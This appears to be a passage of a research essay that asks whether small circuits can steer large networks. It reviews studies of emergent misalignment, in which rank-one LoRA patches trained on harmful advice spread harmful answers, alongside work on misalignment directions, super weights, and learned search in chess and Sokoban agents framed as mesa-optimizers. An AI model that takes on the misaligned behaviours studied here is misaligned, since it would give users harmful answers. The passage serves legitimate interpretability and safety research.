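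In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested whether training such weights can teach a model a task. They trained only the largest 100 to 8,192 weights of two OLMo models and froze the rest. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61 percent in one model and 73 percent in the other to about 25 percent, which is chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the smaller model's MLP output matrices raised its accuracy to 64 percent. Most of the selected weights were merely large, and Subramanian and colleagues used a single learning rate, so a gentler method might do better. They also found that deleting the largest weights of five other models had no measurable effect, so size alone does not make a weight critical.

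### A rank-one patch that spreads harmful answers

A small change can also have a large and much more specific effect. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes the original weights and trains a small patch for some of the matrices. If the patch has rank one, a matrix W that used to turn x into Wx now gives

new output = W x + α (a · x) b

The vectors a and b are learned in training, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The patch reads one direction and writes along one direction, like a neuron without a nonlinear function. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the patch has 10,000 trained numbers instead of 25 million. Patches that could write along several directions often use only one. For most of the tasks in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the vectors a patch added were nearly parallel or opposite, both on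 text from the training set and on text about the Battle of Trafalgar.

Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with a rank-one recipe from Turner and colleagues (2025). They trained a single patch for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, with α set to 256. At regular intervals during training, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score them. The share of harmful answers jumped soon after training began.

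Forty examples of good advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment permanently, even when the model was trained on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that both the effect and its reversal are brittle and depend on superficial features of the data.

A patch this small has little room for instructions on how to write harmful answers, so it presumably draws on abilities the model already has. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) provide evidence for this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They took a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers in one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent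 when they added random directions. In a model they had fine-tuned on openly harmful data, removing the direction lowered the rate from 21 to 10 percent.

Drake and Eberstadt also found that 3.4 percent of Qwen2.5-32B's answers were misaligned after low-rank training on insecure code, compared with 0.3 percent after training all the weights on the same data. They suggest that an update with little capacity lowers the training loss by turning up an existing direction, while a full update can learn the narrow task without doing so. This offers some support for premise 4, because training sometimes uses a broad switch when that is the easiest way to fit the data. However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also produced broad misalignment.

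Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three harmful datasets with rank-32 patches. While each model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of five of its 576 heads with what the original model's heads would have written. The table gives the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned:

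| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. The test used only nine prompts, but the drops are large. Moving the five heads' outputs the other way, into the original model, had a weaker effect, shifting that model's internal state towards misalignment by between a fifth and a half of the full difference. The heads are therefore important for the behaviour but do not produce all of it. Haseeb and Tahir also cite earlier work in which a single direction affected whether a model refuses a request.

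These interventions act as switches with limited reach. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues scored fine-tuned models on 822 prompts and compared the scores with each prompt's distance from the training data, measured inside the original model. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, so prompts that resembled the training data produced more harmful answers. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

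Li and colleagues also dispute a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that models misaligned by different datasets converge on nearly the same direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions learned from the medical-advice and financial-advice datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those learned from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

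A steering component would change its outputs as the situation changed, in ways that kept leading to the same result. The experiments on emergent misalignment count harmful answers, but a model can give many harmful answers that serve no common aim.

### Three bits to choose, many more to choose well

A selector can be small if the rest of the network can carry out whatever it selects. Selecting one of n options takes log₂ n bits, so selecting one of eight takes three. The gate that allows copying from examples needs about one bit. Merullo and colleagues found that three directions in GPT-2 Small were enough to pick out any object in a short list.

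Naming an option is different from knowing which one to name. Suppose that each of eight options is equally likely to be the best, and that a circuit receives a signal of k bits about the situation. Its chance of choosing the best option is at most

2ᵏ / 8

A component that must choose the right one of eight equally likely options succeeds one time in eight if it has no information about which is right. One bit of information raises that to at most one time in four, and it needs three bits to be right every time. It has to get those bits from the situation, which may take a great deal of computation. For example, five bits are enough to specify one of 32 legal moves in a chess position, but finding the best move can be very hard.

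One way to get the bits is to store the answers. If twenty yes-or-no features describe the situation, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible situations. A table with the best of eight options for each takes about three million bits, and each further feature doubles its size. Search avoids the table by predicting what each option would lead to, scoring the predictions and picking the highest score. In the simplest case,

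score of option i = u · z_i

where z_i is a vector that represents the predicted outcome of option i, and u is a direction that represents the objective.

The size of an optimizing component depends on how much of the search the rest of the network already does. If the rest of the network already computes the eight vectors, a small circuit can supply u and compare the scores. Replacing u with another direction would then change which outcomes the network selects for without changing its predictions. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things could differ in little besides u. In such a network, a small part sets the objective of a large search. If nothing else in the network predicts the outcomes, the circuit has to do so itself and is unlikely to stay small.

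### Look-ahead in a chess network

Studies of two game-playing networks show how large learned search can be and how much of the output it controls. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external search over future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which picks a move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 360 attention heads and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The paper uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not, and counts each player's turn as one move.

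In these puzzles, Leela's choice of the first move depends strongly on the square where the third move will land. Patching the vector at that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other moves) by an average of 1.88. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by an average of 0.55, excluding the square where the first move lands and the square that the experimenters had altered. A simple probe could predict the third move from the network's activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy.

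One head in layer 12 often carries this information back to the square where the first move lands. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one attention weight that connects the two squares, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Zeroing that weight had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

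The computation behind this narrow channel is wider. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. They say these heads are not a full explanation, so the complete circuit must be larger.

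They followed only one line of play. Premise 5 would require Leela to compare several, and they did not test whether it does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network processes alternative sequences of moves and can handle information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

Leela's look-ahead does not always determine its final output, however. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network would choose if it skipped its remaining layers. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under similar criteria. The look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. In 63 percent of them, the correct solution lasted until the last MLP overrode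 it.

Most of the forgotten solutions include a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they added a vector at layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

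Here a search finds an answer and heuristics outweigh it, as the dilution argument predicts. But adding a single vector was often enough to reverse the result. A small circuit that wrote such a vector could determine whether the output followed the search or the heuristics, without doing any search itself.

Training also does not reward the override. On the forgotten puzzles, the procedure that generates Leela's training targets would have put an average of 93 percent of the weight on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions probably never occurred in training. Training may fail to correct heuristics that suppress a useful circuit only in rare positions, just as it may fail to remove a harmful circuit that is rarely active.

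### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that an agent that learned the game by trial and error has an internal plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of some levels, the agent walks in circles, which gives the network more time to compute before it commits to a push. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents further evidence from the internals of such an agent that it plans without a built-in model of the game.

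In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm. The network has 96 channels, each a map of the grid, and 59 hold parts of the plan. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means a box or the agent will move right from there. The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them step by step until they meet. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

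| Part of the Sokoban network | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 channels that pass on the next action | Set them to indicate another move | The agent made that move 99.7% of the time |
| 59 channels that hold the plan | Erase what they stored from earlier steps | The solve rate fell by 57.6% |
| The other 37 channels | Erase what they stored from earlier steps | The solve rate fell by 10.5% |

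The table illustrates the bits argument. Choosing one of four moves takes two bits, and four channels are enough to control that choice, but choosing a move that eventually solves the level takes most of the network.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this agent a mesa-optimizer, and its behaviour fits the description of steering. They trained it on 10-by-10 grids, and it solved a 40-by-40 level when they made its path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. Its internal values also differ slightly from the reward that trained it. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the plan does not record its own length. The agent prefers short paths because they connect first, and the experimenters could use this to make it take the longer of two paths.

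The Sokoban agent is good evidence that training can produce search, but it provides little evidence that the search can be a small circuit in a mostly heuristic network. Its network is also built to loop, applying the same three layers three times before each action, and it keeps its plan from one action to the next. An ordinary transformer has no such loop within a forward pass.

### Where a transformer could find a loop

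Search repeatedly generates and evaluates candidates. A program can do this with a short loop, but a transformer uses each layer's weights only once in a forward pass, so it would need a separate copy of the evaluation in every layer that takes part. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that gradient descent is unlikely to build these copies, because it improves each weight on the assumption that the others stay the same, and one copy may be useless without the rest. This would also undercut an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training favours search because search is a compact algorithm, since an algorithm that is compact in a programming language can be bulky in a transformer.

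The essay's author has doubts about the objection. The draft breaks off because the author found research suggesting that transformers can learn to run a form of gradient descent internally. In the comments, the author concedes that the central idea is apparently wrong. A note at the top retracts the concession because the research concerned a simplified one-layer transformer and very particular problems.

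On coordination between layers, one commenter suggests that self-attention is already close to a step of gradient descent, so each layer would not have to learn the step from scratch. Another points out that if a single optimization step lowers the loss, training will reinforce it even when no other layer does anything similar. Later layers could then add steps one at a time.

The objection is also weaker for options that a network can evaluate in parallel. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so one set of evaluation weights can score eight options written at eight positions. It needs more layers only when one result depends on another. Leela looks up to seven moves ahead in 15 layers. But the number of possibilities grows quickly, and eight options at each of three steps give 512 sequences. The number of layers also limits how many dependent steps fit into one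 pass.

A model does have a loop when it writes text, as a commenter on the essay points out about models that reason at length before answering. To write 1,000 tokens, a model with 36 layers applies those layers 1,000 times, and each new token can depend on everything it has written so far. It can list several plans, work out their consequences and pick one. The author accepts that models can do this in words, but distinguishes it from running an optimization algorithm inside a single forward pass.

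This distinction affects how large the component must be. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. What the top layers compute at one position can reach the bottom layers at the next only through the token the model writes. A token from Llama 2's vocabulary carries at most about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000). A search with many dependent steps must therefore leave most of its intermediate results in the text, where people can see them but may not recognise what they mean. The whole network takes part in such a search, but a small circuit could still influence it by biasing the comparison between written options or by deciding which line of reasoning the model continues.

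A loop can also correct a network that overrides its own search. With enough external search, the full Leela engine solves forgotten puzzles, though it takes longer than it would using the move preferences from just before the final layer.

### How sharp a definition the argument needs

The game-playing networks only partly fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Leela represents future moves, but the standard it compares them against is less clear. The Sokoban agent represents targets and obstacles explicitly, but its preference for short paths exists only in the order in which paths connect.

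Premises 1 to 4 do not depend on the definition, because they concern a circuit's influence and its survival in training. Premise 5 depends less on a sharp boundary than on what happens in unfamiliar situations. A table of memorised moves and a search can behave identically on every training level. On a new level the table has no entry, while the search may still reach its objective, as the Sokoban agent did on a grid sixteen times the usual area. An experimenter can test for this difference by changing the situation and checking whether the outputs change as needed to keep the outcome the same, and the answer can be a matter of degree.

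The stronger claim that a network contains no optimizer at all requires a sharp definition of "optimizer". Finding no explicit objective in the weights does not rule out a preference like the Sokoban agent's for short paths, which affects what the agent does even though no channel represents it.
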